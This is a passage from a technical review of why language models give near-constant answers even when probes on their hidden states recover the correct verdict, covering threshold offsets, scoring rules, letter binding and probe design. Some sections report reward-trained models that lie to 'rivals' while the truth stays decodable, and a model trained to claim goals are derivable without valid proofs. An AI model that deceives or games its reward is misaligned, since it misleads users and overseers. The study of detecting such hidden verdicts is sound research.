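As model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the ranking improved and the margins moved to the middle of the scale. According to the table of predicted accuracies, the better ranking would not have improved accuracy without the recentring. Forced-choice results changed little from 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.010 and then to 0.008.

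Three models from one family are weak evidence for a general effect of model size. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of models on a different judgment. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to 3, and the correct answer is Yes when the score is above zero. A model's threshold is the score at which it answers Yes half the time.

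In the Qwen3 family, larger models had thresholds closer to zero. Some of that trend comes from how Dong and colleagues calculate the threshold, because a model that discriminates better gets a threshold closer to zero even if its bias is the same. Across all families, size and threshold were unrelated. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, on opposite sides of the correct value.

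The direction of the bias, like its size, varies between models. Dong and colleagues could measure the thresholds of 21 models well when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of these answered Yes too rarely. A shifted threshold can produce a constant NO just as it produces Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES.

### Whether instruction tuning causes the offset

Developers train assistants to give answers that people accept, which might teach a model to agree. Villuri and colleagues tested this idea on the untuned base version of Qwen3-0.6B. It had a margin AUC of 0.91 and an offset of 2.6, and it answered YES almost every time. If the margins were normally distributed, that offset would produce about six NO answers in 1,200. The small model's offset was therefore present before instruction tuning. The base version of Qwen3-4B had almost no offset (−0.2) and an accuracy of 91.4%.

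Tuning may have increased the offset, which was 2.6 in the base model and 4.6 in the tuned one, but the difference could also come from the prompts. The base model received plain text to complete, and the tuned model received a chat format. When Villuri and colleagues gave the tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model the plain-text prompt, its margin AUC fell to 0.60. That prompt therefore disrupts the ranking as well as the threshold, so this test can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompt format.

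These two models are also poor test cases for the effect of human preference training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the small models in the family get much of their ability from strong-to-weak distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

Yan and colleagues found a similar collapse in the base versions of Qwen3.5, with "unknown" in place of YES. The models read facts and rules about invented categories, such as "Every marn is a pavo", and judged whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The three labels were equally common, so a constant answer would score 33.3%. On a test set with reworded rules, the 0.8-billion-parameter base model chose "unknown" every time. The 9-billion-parameter base model chose it for 97.2% of examples, although a probe on its hidden states was right 87.3% of the time. After instruction tuning, the 9-billion-parameter model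 chose "unknown" for 99.9% of examples.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the bias begins with how often certain words appear in pretraining text and that instruction tuning strengthens it. Results from their base models support an early origin, though they did not measure word frequencies. The evidence that tuning strengthens the bias is mixed. They compared only the logits of the three label words, on examples built like the probes' training examples. The tuned 9-billion-parameter model was less accurate than its base version (57.3% against 62.7%), but the tuned 4-billion-parameter model was much more accurate than its base version (57.5% against 36.6%).

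Instruction tuning can also remove a constant answer. Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Two of the base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, answered "False" almost every time, while probes on their hidden states separated true from false statements perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, fixed this in both models.

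But a shifted threshold was only part of the fault in both models. OLMo 2's scores had a class separation of only 0.80, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.71. Apertus's separation was −0.88, an AUC of about 0.27, so false statements usually received a higher score for "True" than true ones did. Moving a threshold adds the same amount to every margin and leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot produce an AUC below 0.5. Laubrock suggests that the scores may have reflected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Fine-tuning changed the ranking itself, raising the separation to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the maximum the test could register in Apertus.

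On another of Laubrock's tasks, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, tuning instead reduced the average separation by 0.34. Many of those models also gave nearly constant answers, and some of these had the order of their scores reversed. Diagnosing a shifted threshold therefore requires measuring the margin's AUC as well as observing a constant answer.

None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of instruction tuning. Laubrock suspects that the pretraining data of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already included text resembling instructions, so a "base" model may have had some of the same training. But the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 results show that a model can give a near-constant answer before its developers tune it as an assistant.

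### What a causal test would require

Villuri and colleagues measured the offset and corrected for it outside the model, by comparing the margin with a different threshold rather than altering the hidden states. Their results show that the loss occurs at the step from margin to answer, but not which part of the network makes the average margin so large, or whether changing that part would preserve the ranking.

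Dong and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to decisions about using tools. They added a fixed vector, derived from each model's own internal activity, to its hidden states while keeping the weights frozen. On a benchmark of when to call a tool, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model made a call on 37% of examples without steering and 55% with it. For gemma-2-9b, the share rose from 24% to 29%. Mistral's accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which could reflect the mix of examples or a small loss of discrimination.

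They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. This moved the threshold without significantly changing how well the models separated cases that called for action from cases that did not. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the threshold and the ranking can change separately inside a model, but it comes from a different task. Nobody has yet shown that a comparable direction controls Qwen3-0.6B's answers about logic.

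The evidence for this account of Qwen3-0.6B is also narrow. All the tasks are synthetic and in English, and none of the models tested exceeds 8 billion parameters. Nearly nine in ten of the altered conclusions in the main set are simple reversals, and some of those look implausible even without the premises. Villuri and colleagues have not tested whether the margin ranks answers this well on ordinary questions, where the correct label is sometimes uncertain.

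## Other places where a correct verdict is lost before the answer

In Qwen3-0.6B, information about validity reached the margin, but a shifted threshold kept it out of the answer. The loss can also happen when a model scores the permitted labels, when an experimenter adds up the scores of a longer answer, when the model has to match its verdict to a letter, or when it writes a reply without a verdict. A belief from training can also compete with the evidence in the prompt. All of these can bring accuracy close to chance, but they produce different patterns in the scores.

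### Turning a hidden state into label scores

Yan and colleagues compared several ways of reading the answer to their true/false/unknown problems. A probe and the three label logits both use the hidden state at the tag that opens the answer. A string score instead adds up the log probabilities of every token in the label and the closing tag.

The table shows accuracy on 1,000 problems with reworded rules, for three instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models. A constant answer scores 33.3%.

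| Model size | Probe | Label logits | First token of the string | Whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 66.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 billion | 77.4% | 56.1% | 55.2% | 33.3% |
| 9 billion | 83.0% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 33.3% |

The 2-billion-parameter model is already at chance when its label logits decide the answer. The two larger models lose 21 and 26 points between the probe and the logits, and lose the rest when the whole string decides the answer instead of the first token. On the whole string, the 9-billion-parameter model's answer was "unknown" for 999 of the 1,000 problems.

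Yan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from probe to logits to label vectors that do not line up with the direction in the hidden state that carries the answer. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because the probe fits its own constant for each of the three labels, while the logits keep whatever offsets the model has. Part of the drop could therefore come from those offsets, which act like a misplaced threshold.

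The probe also benefits from familiar wording. The 9-billion-parameter model's probe scored 97.2% on problems worded like its training examples, 14 points higher than on the reworded problems. The logits scored 57.3% on the familiar wording and 57.4% on the new one. A simple word-count classifier, without a language model, scored 64.0% on the familiar wording and 38.1% on the reworded problems. The reworded set is therefore the fairer comparison, and on it the probe's lead over the logits is 26 points rather than 40.

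Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, found a smaller loss on algebra word problems with five answer options. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% correctly, while a probe on its hidden states got 52%. The probe is a small neural network that reads all 28 layers and is trained on labelled problems. Some of its lead may come from that training, so the seven-point gap is not a clean measure of what is lost at the model's output step.

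When a correct verdict is really lost at this step, the label logits separate right from wrong answers poorly at every threshold, while a probe at the same position separates them well.

### Adding up a whole answer string

The first term in a string score reflects the choice between labels. The later terms reflect how predictable the rest of the string is after the label, which may have little to do with the problem.

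Invented numbers show how the sum can overturn the first token's preference.

| Answer | First token | Rest of the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | −0.9 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| unknown | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.7 |

The first token favours "true" by 0.5. But the model gives the closing tag a much higher probability after "unknown" than after "true", which gives "unknown" an advantage of 2.3 on that tag and a lead of 1.8 in total. If that advantage is about the same on every prompt, it acts as a threshold offset, and "true" can win only when its first token leads by more than 2.3.

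The results for the 9-billion-parameter model fit this account. Summing had shifted the scores without changing their order, so once Yan and colleagues added one fixed number to each label's string score, the model was right on 60.2% of the problems. This was slightly more than it got right using the first token alone.

A correct verdict may be lost because of answer length. Each extra token lowers an answer's total score, so raw sums can favour short options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the answer, but this changes what the score means. According to *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), applying softmax to the sums gives the model's own probabilities for the candidate strings, whereas the length-adjusted version is a rule of thumb with no such interpretation.

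Answer length does not explain this collapse. When Yan and colleagues averaged each answer's score over its tokens instead of summing, the 9-billion-parameter model still chose "unknown" 99.9% of the time. Accuracy also stayed at 33.3% when they replaced the answer words with the letters A, B and C, which are equally long, but it rose to 49.6% when the prompt listed the options beside their letters. This 16-point gain shows that the form of the answer matters a good deal for this model, although Yan and colleagues treat the letter test as evidence that the collapse does not depend on it.

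Yan and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of prompt wording and labels. The same model averaged 38.3% on string scores, and its best combination reached 56.3%. They write that the collapse persisted in 87–96% of configurations across models. But the figure for this model, 0.886, cannot be a share of 20 configurations. It is more likely the average share of answers that went to the most common label.

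The collapse also depends on the task. On ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one text supports another, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.8% with uncorrected string scores. Cook and Song compared scoring methods on 11 models and five text-classification datasets in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026). The choice of method rarely made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), scoring a single letter and scoring the full answer gave accuracies only 2–3 points apart.

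Cook and Song also propose decision-only scoring, which would avoid the problem in the invented example. It counts a token only where the permitted labels diverge. "True", "false" and "unknown" diverge at the first token, so the method would ignore the closing tag. On Yan and colleagues' problems, this is equivalent to using the first-token score, which gave the 9-billion-parameter model 56.8% instead of 33.3%. Comparing the first-token and full-string scores is also an easy way to test for this kind of loss. When it occurs, the labels selected by the first-token score vary with the prompt and beat chance, while the full-string score nearly always selects the same label.

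### Matching a verdict to a letter

In Villuri and colleagues' prompts with letter labels, B meant the conclusion was supported and A meant it was unsupported. When the options were listed in one order, Qwen3-4B's margin for the "supported" letter had an AUC of 0.03, compared with 0.979 when the labels were YES and NO. The scores still contained almost all the information about validity, but with the sign reversed.

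When the ranking is reversed, a threshold can score at most 50%, by putting every prompt on the same side. Villuri and colleagues got about that score when they fitted one. Swapping the two letters would recover the information, but an experimenter would need some labelled examples to know that they should be swapped.

A reversed ranking can affect the answers in two ways. If the margins are centred on the threshold, accuracy falls far below chance, and would be about 9% for bell-shaped margins with an AUC of 0.03. If the margins are offset so that they all fall on one side of the threshold, the model gives the same letter every time and scores 50%, so its answers look just like those of Qwen3-0.6B. The AUC distinguishes this second case from Qwen3-0.6B, because it is close to 0 for a reversed ranking and was 0.887 for Qwen3-0.6B.

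The AUC shows that the mapping is reversed but not why. One possible cause is a tendency to treat A as the affirmative answer, since A usually comes first.

There is separate evidence that models choose an option before they attach a letter to it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on four-option questions. They trained probes at the line break after the last option and at the start of the answer to identify the winning option. They then shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in their original order.

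After shuffling, the probes at the line break could still identify the position of the winning text but no longer its letter. Near the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. The models had therefore selected an option by the end of the list and determined its letter later. Wong and colleagues did not set out to study failures of this second step, but their results show where one could occur even when the model has selected the correct option.

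Reversal seems to be an extreme case. When Cook and Song replaced full labels with single-token identifiers, accuracy fell by 3–6 points on average, but the models' confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

### Replies that contain no answer

Free-form replies can fail even when the scores are good. Villuri and colleagues found that 113 of Qwen3-8B's 1,200 replies contained no YES or NO, which held its accuracy to 84.8%. Of the 1,087 replies that did contain an answer, 93.7% were right. Choosing by the margin, with one fitted threshold, gave 94.2% accuracy on all 1,200 prompts, so the model had lost almost nothing before it began to write.

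The 113 unreadable replies were probably not a random sample. In the readable replies, the model wrote YES 614 times and NO 473 times. Under forced choice, 53.1% of its margins were positive, which corresponds to about 637 YES and 563 NO answers. If the readable replies agreed with the margins, about 90 of the unreadable replies would have been NO and 23 YES. Dropping them would then remove mostly prompts that the model classified as wrong, and overstate its tendency to answer YES.

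*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to rate people's behaviour as good or bad, and some replies could not be read as either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge, following its ethical guidelines. Llama 2 13B's replies were unreadable mostly because it added long explanations that contained both "good" and "bad". A program that searches for either word would find one in such a reply, but it might not be the model's verdict.

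In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise where a cultural norm applies, only 4 of 21 models produced any unreadable replies. The researchers reread these replies with more permissive rules, then repeated the questions whose replies were still unreadable, but this never produced a readable answer. The benchmark keeps the items that remained unreadable in the total but does not count them as errors of any type, so a model that often fails to give a readable answer can appear to make fewer errors.

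Scoring software can also make missing answers look like a constant answer. If a script records every reply without the word YES as NO, a model that doesn't follow the requested format will seem to answer NO to everything. Counting the replies that contain neither word, and those that contain both, reveals this before anyone looks at the model's internals.

### When the prompt contradicts a prior belief

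A model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the prompt. It should then be accurate when the two agree and often wrong when they conflict, so a test needs both kinds of question.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) made that comparison with short logical arguments. In some, logic and plausibility agreed, because a believable conclusion followed from the premises or an unbelievable one did not. In others, they conflicted. Of 14 models, 12 were more accurate when the two agreed, and the average difference was 10.8 points. The difference was below 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for weaker ones.

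A model's prior belief does not always override the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a single passage contradicted their training, four of five models followed the passage at least 94% of the time. Reading an answer off a passage is easier than judging an argument, which may explain part of the difference.

Ding and Zhang argue that prior belief blocks the answer on their 80 questions about stories that contradict common sense. They tested nine instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probes on the hidden states were at least 96.9% accurate for every model, but the models' Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

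Ding and Zhang reject the idea that blind answering explains these scores, because 47.5% of the correct answers (38 of 80) are Yes. But a model that always answers Yes would score 47.5%, and one that always answers No would score 52.5%. Both figures lie within the range they report. Their breakdown shows how often each model answered Yes, but its accuracies differ from their main results by up to 2.5 points.

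| Model | Yes answers out of 80 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34 | 37.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70 | 45.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64 | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74 | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 47.5% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 80 | 47.5% | 50.0% |

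Two of the nine models answered blindly, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B came close. The other five varied their answers more, but only the smallest model's balanced accuracy was far from 50%.

Prior belief also explains these scores poorly. Common sense gives the wrong answer to all of these questions, so a model that relied on it would score close to 0%, not 50%. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B leaned noticeably toward 0%. Ding and Zhang also tested Qwen2.5-7B on 80 questions where the story agreed with common sense, and it got 53.7% right, only three more than on the contrary set. A model that relied on common sense should have done far better on those 80 questions.

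The probe's accuracy and the Yes/No score, which differ by 50 points, seem to be measured against different labels. Ding and Zhang paired each question with a reversed version, so that "does smoking cause cancer?" would become "does cancer cause smoking?". They describe training the probe on 80 forward and 80 reversed rows, and its reported accuracies on the contrary questions, such as 99.4%, are possible with 160 rows but not with 80. The probe therefore seems to have distinguished forward questions from reversed ones, while the Yes/No score measured right answers to 80 questions.

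Ding and Zhang's label is partly confounded with question format, so they base their claim about the hidden states on a more controlled test. It uses six types of story to separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right about every story. The model was too, answering Yes to all 48 stories with a direct cause and to none of the other 96. The test supports the claim that the hidden states encode causal direction, but because the model's answers were correct, it does not show a verdict being lost.

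In their study, the strongest sign of a loss comes from changing the answer format. The table shows how often each of two models chose the correct option on the contrary questions.

| Answer format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No: is this a "real" cause? | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Yes or No: did one thing cause the other? | 26.3% | 68.8% |
| Choose the direction of an arrow | 71.3% | 97.5% |
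| Choose between two directions labelled A and B | 98.8% | 100% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models know the direction of causation but fail to express it in an ordinary Yes or No. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the correct answer was always Yes in the Yes/No formats and always A in the last format. A bias toward No would produce the low scores, and a model that always chose A would score 100% in the last format.

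In a separate test, where A stood for "Yes", B stood for "No", and A was again always correct, Qwen2.5-7B chose A only about 38% of the time. Its near-perfect score with the two directions is therefore unlikely to come only from a habit of picking the first letter. Repeating the directions test with the order reversed would show how much of the score depends on position.

The low Yes/No scores seem to come more from a bias toward answering No than from the influence of common sense. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right on 31.2% of the plain causal questions when the story contradicted common sense, and on only 38.8% when the story agreed with it. The bias also depends on the wording. The instruct version answered Yes to 70% of the original 80 questions but to only 26% of the plain causal ones. Similarly, rewording the logic prompts could change the answer from always YES to always NO.

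## Telling a missing signal from a probe that cannot read it

In most of the failures described so far, a probe or the answer scores distinguished right prompts from wrong ones even though the model's answers did not. Sometimes the probe does no better than the answers. The model may then have no signal that separates the two kinds of prompt, or it may have one that this particular probe cannot read. The probe is a separate classifier built by a researcher, so it can fail whether or not the model's answers have collapsed.

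### Four combinations of answers and probes

The experiments by Villuri and colleagues include an example of every combination.

| Model and task | Answers | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | YES every time | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, long paths on a grid | YES every time | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 92.3% right | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic, probe at layer 0 | 92.3% right | 0.500 |

Layer 0 holds the vector the model assigns to a token before any attention step. The probe in the last row read the final token, which is the same for every prompt, so it gave every prompt the same score. Its AUC was therefore exactly 0.500, even though the model judged those prompts well.

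A model computes its answers from its hidden states, so if it answers accurately, at least one of those states must hold the relevant information. If a probe fails on such a model, the problem is the probe or where it reads. But if the model answers YES to every prompt and the probe is also near chance, we can't tell from the model's answers whether its hidden states contain the information.

### When the labels coincide

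A constant answer also limits what a probe can be trained to predict. Let G be whether the claim in the prompt is right, A the model's answer, and C whether that answer is right. The table gives all three on six invented prompts for a model that always answers YES and, for comparison, a model that sometimes answers NO.

| Prompt | G: claim is right | A: stuck model | C: stuck model is right | A: second model | C: second model is right |
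|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | YES | 1 | YES | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | YES | 1 | YES | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | YES | 1 | NO | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | YES | 0 | YES | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | YES | 0 | NO | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | YES | 0 | NO | 1 |

For the stuck model, C equals G on every row, so training a probe to predict the model's mistakes is the same as training it to predict whether the claim is true. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model has any information about its own reliability.

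A probe for the stuck model's answer fails in a different way. All six labels are YES, so a classifier has nothing to separate. The AUC is undefined rather than 0.5, because there are no YES–NO pairs to compare.

For the second model, G and C differ on prompts 3, 5 and 6, so the two probes have different targets and can get different scores. More prompts of the same kind would not help with the stuck model. To study whether its hidden states predict its mistakes, a researcher needs a wording that sometimes makes it answer NO.

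Labels can also coincide in a model whose answers vary. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be reading either. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so any pair of prompts the probe ranks correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other, and its AUCs for the truth and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

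A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained with rewards to play this game, lied to rivals every time. The truth could still be read from its hidden states on rival prompts, where a probe trained on both ally and rival prompts had an AUC of 1.000. The probe trained only on ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 on the same hidden states, so its low score did not mean that the truth was missing. The probe trained on both kinds of prompt had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may simply read a retained copy.

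Two of Jayabahu's other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each always reported the same bit to rivals, whatever the true bit was. This collapse was easy to miss because they lied to rivals 53.5% and 46.5% of the time, which looked random, and because the letters they wrote still varied, since every prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1. Splitting the answers by the true bit revealed it. In both models, probes trained on allies and rivals together read the true bit perfectly.

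In ordinary use, the label hardest to separate from correctness is the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their own answers, then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction fitted only to correctness labels ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight tests on a new subject. This comparison can't be made for a model that endorses everything, because there are no rejected answers to compare.

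### An ant on a grid

In a second task by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B gave a constant answer and the probe found very little. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows moves such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The candidate answer gives a final position for the ant, and the model judges whether that position is right.

This maze task is designed so that the candidate alone does not reveal whether it is right. Each wrong candidate is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong candidates come from the same set of positions. A probe given only the candidate had an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level.

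| Length of path | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Candidate-only AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 | 0.500 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.500 |

The model answered YES to every prompt, on both short and long paths. On short paths, the probe still separated right from wrong candidates moderately well. It did best at layer 18, which was also the best layer for the logic prompts. A faulty procedure therefore probably doesn't explain the low score on long paths. Villuri and colleagues conclude that long paths leave no hidden verdict to recover.

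That conclusion is reasonable if it means that their probe could detect almost nothing, but the AUC of 0.581 looks more like a faint signal than none. If half of the 1,600 long-path prompts had right candidates and the prompts were independent, an uninformative probe's AUC would have a standard error of about 0.014, which puts 0.581 more than five standard errors above 0.5. Some of that excess could come from choosing the best layer.

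It is harder to conclude that the model had computed nothing useful. Villuri and colleagues define what a model knows as what a linear classifier can predict from its hidden states, so their result shows only that such a classifier did not find the signal. Suppose the hidden state contained the ant's true horizontal position minus the position in the candidate. The difference would be 0 for a right candidate and perhaps −4, 2 or 6 for wrong ones. No single cutoff separates 0 from numbers on both sides of it, so a linear probe could fail to distinguish right candidates from wrong ones even though the model had found the endpoint. Training a probe to predict the ant's coordinates, instead of whether the candidate is right, would test this.

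The test was also demanding because it applied each probe to paths of a length it had not been trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states carried a signal about the longer lists that the first probe could not read. Training and testing a maze probe on paths of the same length would show whether the maze probes missed a signal in a similar way.

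The task is within reach of at least some small models. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 52.5% of its maze prompts, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799. A low score for the smaller model could therefore plausibly reflect a real limit on what it computes, although the experiment cannot establish that.

### How a probe misses a signal that exists

A probe may fail because it reads a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer. In one version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, so the model must infer the bit. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 deeper. When the prompt stated the bit outright, a probe could read it by layer 4.

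A probe on an early layer can also score well without tracking truth. On Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but on negated statements those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0. They had learned something that reverses when a "not" appears. Arithmetic became readable in later layers, and a probe at layer 12 reached only about 0.65 on sums with one operation. The test is to fit a probe at every layer and compare scores across all of them, using separate data to choose any single layer.

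A probe may be able to read information at the end of the conclusion but not at the end of the prompt. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) acknowledges that reading only the last token, at two fixed layers, can discard earlier information that predicts the outcome. Counting positions back from the end is also unreliable across models, because chat formats add different numbers of tokens before the answer. Jayabahu found that the third token from the end plays a different role in Llama than in Gemma. A better test reads several positions defined by their role, such as the end of the claim, the end of the question and the point just before the answer.

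**The number of examples.** Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, looked for a subtle signal of how badly a model will predict the next token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the signal became clear only with roughly 400,000 to 540,000 training tokens, or 450 to 600 for each of the 896 numbers in a hidden state. With fewer tokens, repeated fits gave closely matching estimates that were too low, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that a probe had enough data.

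This is not a general requirement. Jayabahu's perfect probes used 700 prompts on a much wider model, because the bit was a far stronger signal. A researcher can check with a learning curve, training the probe on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the score is still rising when the probe trains on all the data, it needs more examples.

Compressing the hidden states reduces the number of examples a probe needs, but it can discard the signal. The usual method keeps the directions along which the states vary most. In a small GPT-2 model, the top ten of these directions accounted for only 3.7% of the direction that Carmichael's probe used. Kazei compressed each state to 16 numbers and guarded against this problem by repeating the analysis with between 4 and 64 numbers.

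**Non-linear coding.** A small neural network can read patterns that a linear probe cannot, such as the difference of zero in the maze example. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared what such a network could read with what the model could be made to do. Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states over prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average over prompts without them, and added the difference to the hidden state of a new prompt.

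Adding a vector produced right answers in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, even though the answer could not be read at any layer beforehand using the model's own output vectors. A two-layer neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten, so it was present there in a form that the simpler readout missed. No method recovered it in the other five. In those, the added vector may have caused the model to compute a new answer, so they are not clear cases of a hidden answer.

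Testing for non-linear coding therefore means fitting a small neural network on the same training data and scoring it on the same held-out cases. The network can also exploit shortcuts more easily than a linear probe can, so it needs the same controls against false positives as any other probe.

A probe trained on plain statements may fail when the prompt includes a question about them. Poulis and colleagues compared "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple factual statements, the directions learned from the two formats were almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained on the plain format did much worse on the question format. One way to test for this problem is to train a new probe on the question format.

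Training a new probe can also create a failure. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally prompts for each version. The new probes' AUCs on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some instructions had made the model invert the truth. A single probe, trained on another version of the instruction and used without retraining, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Where the new probe scored 0.080, the single probe scored 0.986 on the same prompts, although both had scored perfectly on ally prompts.

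On the queue task, by contrast, probes trained on the task itself did better. They reached 1.000, while a probe carried over from prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282. Since either kind of probe can give misleading results, a study that changes the format should report both.

### A probe whose cutoff has moved

Training can also push a probe's scores past its cutoff while leaving their order almost unchanged. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a 3-billion-parameter model sets of facts and rules and asked it whether a goal followed from them. They trained it with rewards for answering DERIVABLE, even without a valid proof. In ten runs the model collapsed, answering DERIVABLE for at least 80% of the goals that did not follow and for nearly all of those that did.

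A probe fitted before this training told the two kinds of goal apart with 99% accuracy. The same probe, unchanged, still had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 on the ten collapsed models. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55–98% of the underivable goals as derivable. On a balanced test set, that would limit its accuracy to between 51% and 72.5%, and a researcher who reported only accuracy might conclude that training had erased the verdict.

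The probe classified a goal as "derivable" if its score was above 0. In the runs that stayed honest, underivable goals had average scores between −9 and −18. In the collapsed runs, their averages were between +2 and +13, while derivable goals averaged between +22 and +27. Most underivable goals had crossed the cutoff but still scored below the derivable ones. This resembles the threshold offset in Qwen3-0.6B's margin, except that here the scores moved along a direction inside the network and training caused the shift.

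The result was a little weaker on a harder version of the task, where the original probe was 90% accurate. In six collapsed runs, that probe's AUC was between 0.895 and 0.953. Reporting AUC alongside accuracy is enough to catch this kind of failure, and plotting the scores for each class shows which way they moved.

### Signals that some models do not keep in readable form

A researcher may try every layer, add data and use a non-linear probe, and still find very little. Carmichael argues that some models really lack a signal that others have. This signal is a correlation between a probe's score and the model's error in predicting the next token, after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the hidden-state vector.

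The cleanest comparison comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same text with the same general recipe. Three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel units within each attention step) had correlations of 0.100 to 0.106, while six versions with other shapes had correlations of 0.21 to 0.38. No layer of the three low-scoring models reached 0.21. A small neural network raised their correlations only to 0.139 and 0.172, and the correlations stayed low even with much more data than Carmichael judged sufficient.

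Even here the signal was faint but still present. When Carmichael shuffled the labels ten times for one of the low-scoring models, the highest correlation was 0.051, about half the correlation with the real labels. The same model had scored 0.314 early in its training, so its architecture could support the signal, but the signal then faded while the model's predictions kept improving.

The study's title names architecture as the cause, but its results suggest that training matters too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads, yet their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. Within Pythia, 24 layers and 16 heads always occur together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

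A model that lacks this signal can still have others, so a failed probe for one property is weak evidence about another property of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that scored low in Carmichael's study, but Poulis and colleagues trained almost perfect probes for simple factual truth on its instruction-tuned version. Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.091, against 0.263 for a Qwen model of the same size. Yet Kazei found a stronger signal of whether a model's answers would be right in the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. Kazei's probes had to beat predictions from the question's text but not from the model's own confidence, which may explain part of the contrast.

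### Positive controls and statistical power

A positive control is a case where the probe should succeed. For the parcel prompts, a simple control is to test whether the probe can detect if the conclusion contains "not", since that information is certainly in the prompt. If it can't, something is wrong with the code, the layer or the position. Passing this test shows only that the probe can find an obvious property. The short maze paths are a better control for the long ones, because they require the same kind of judgment from the same model.

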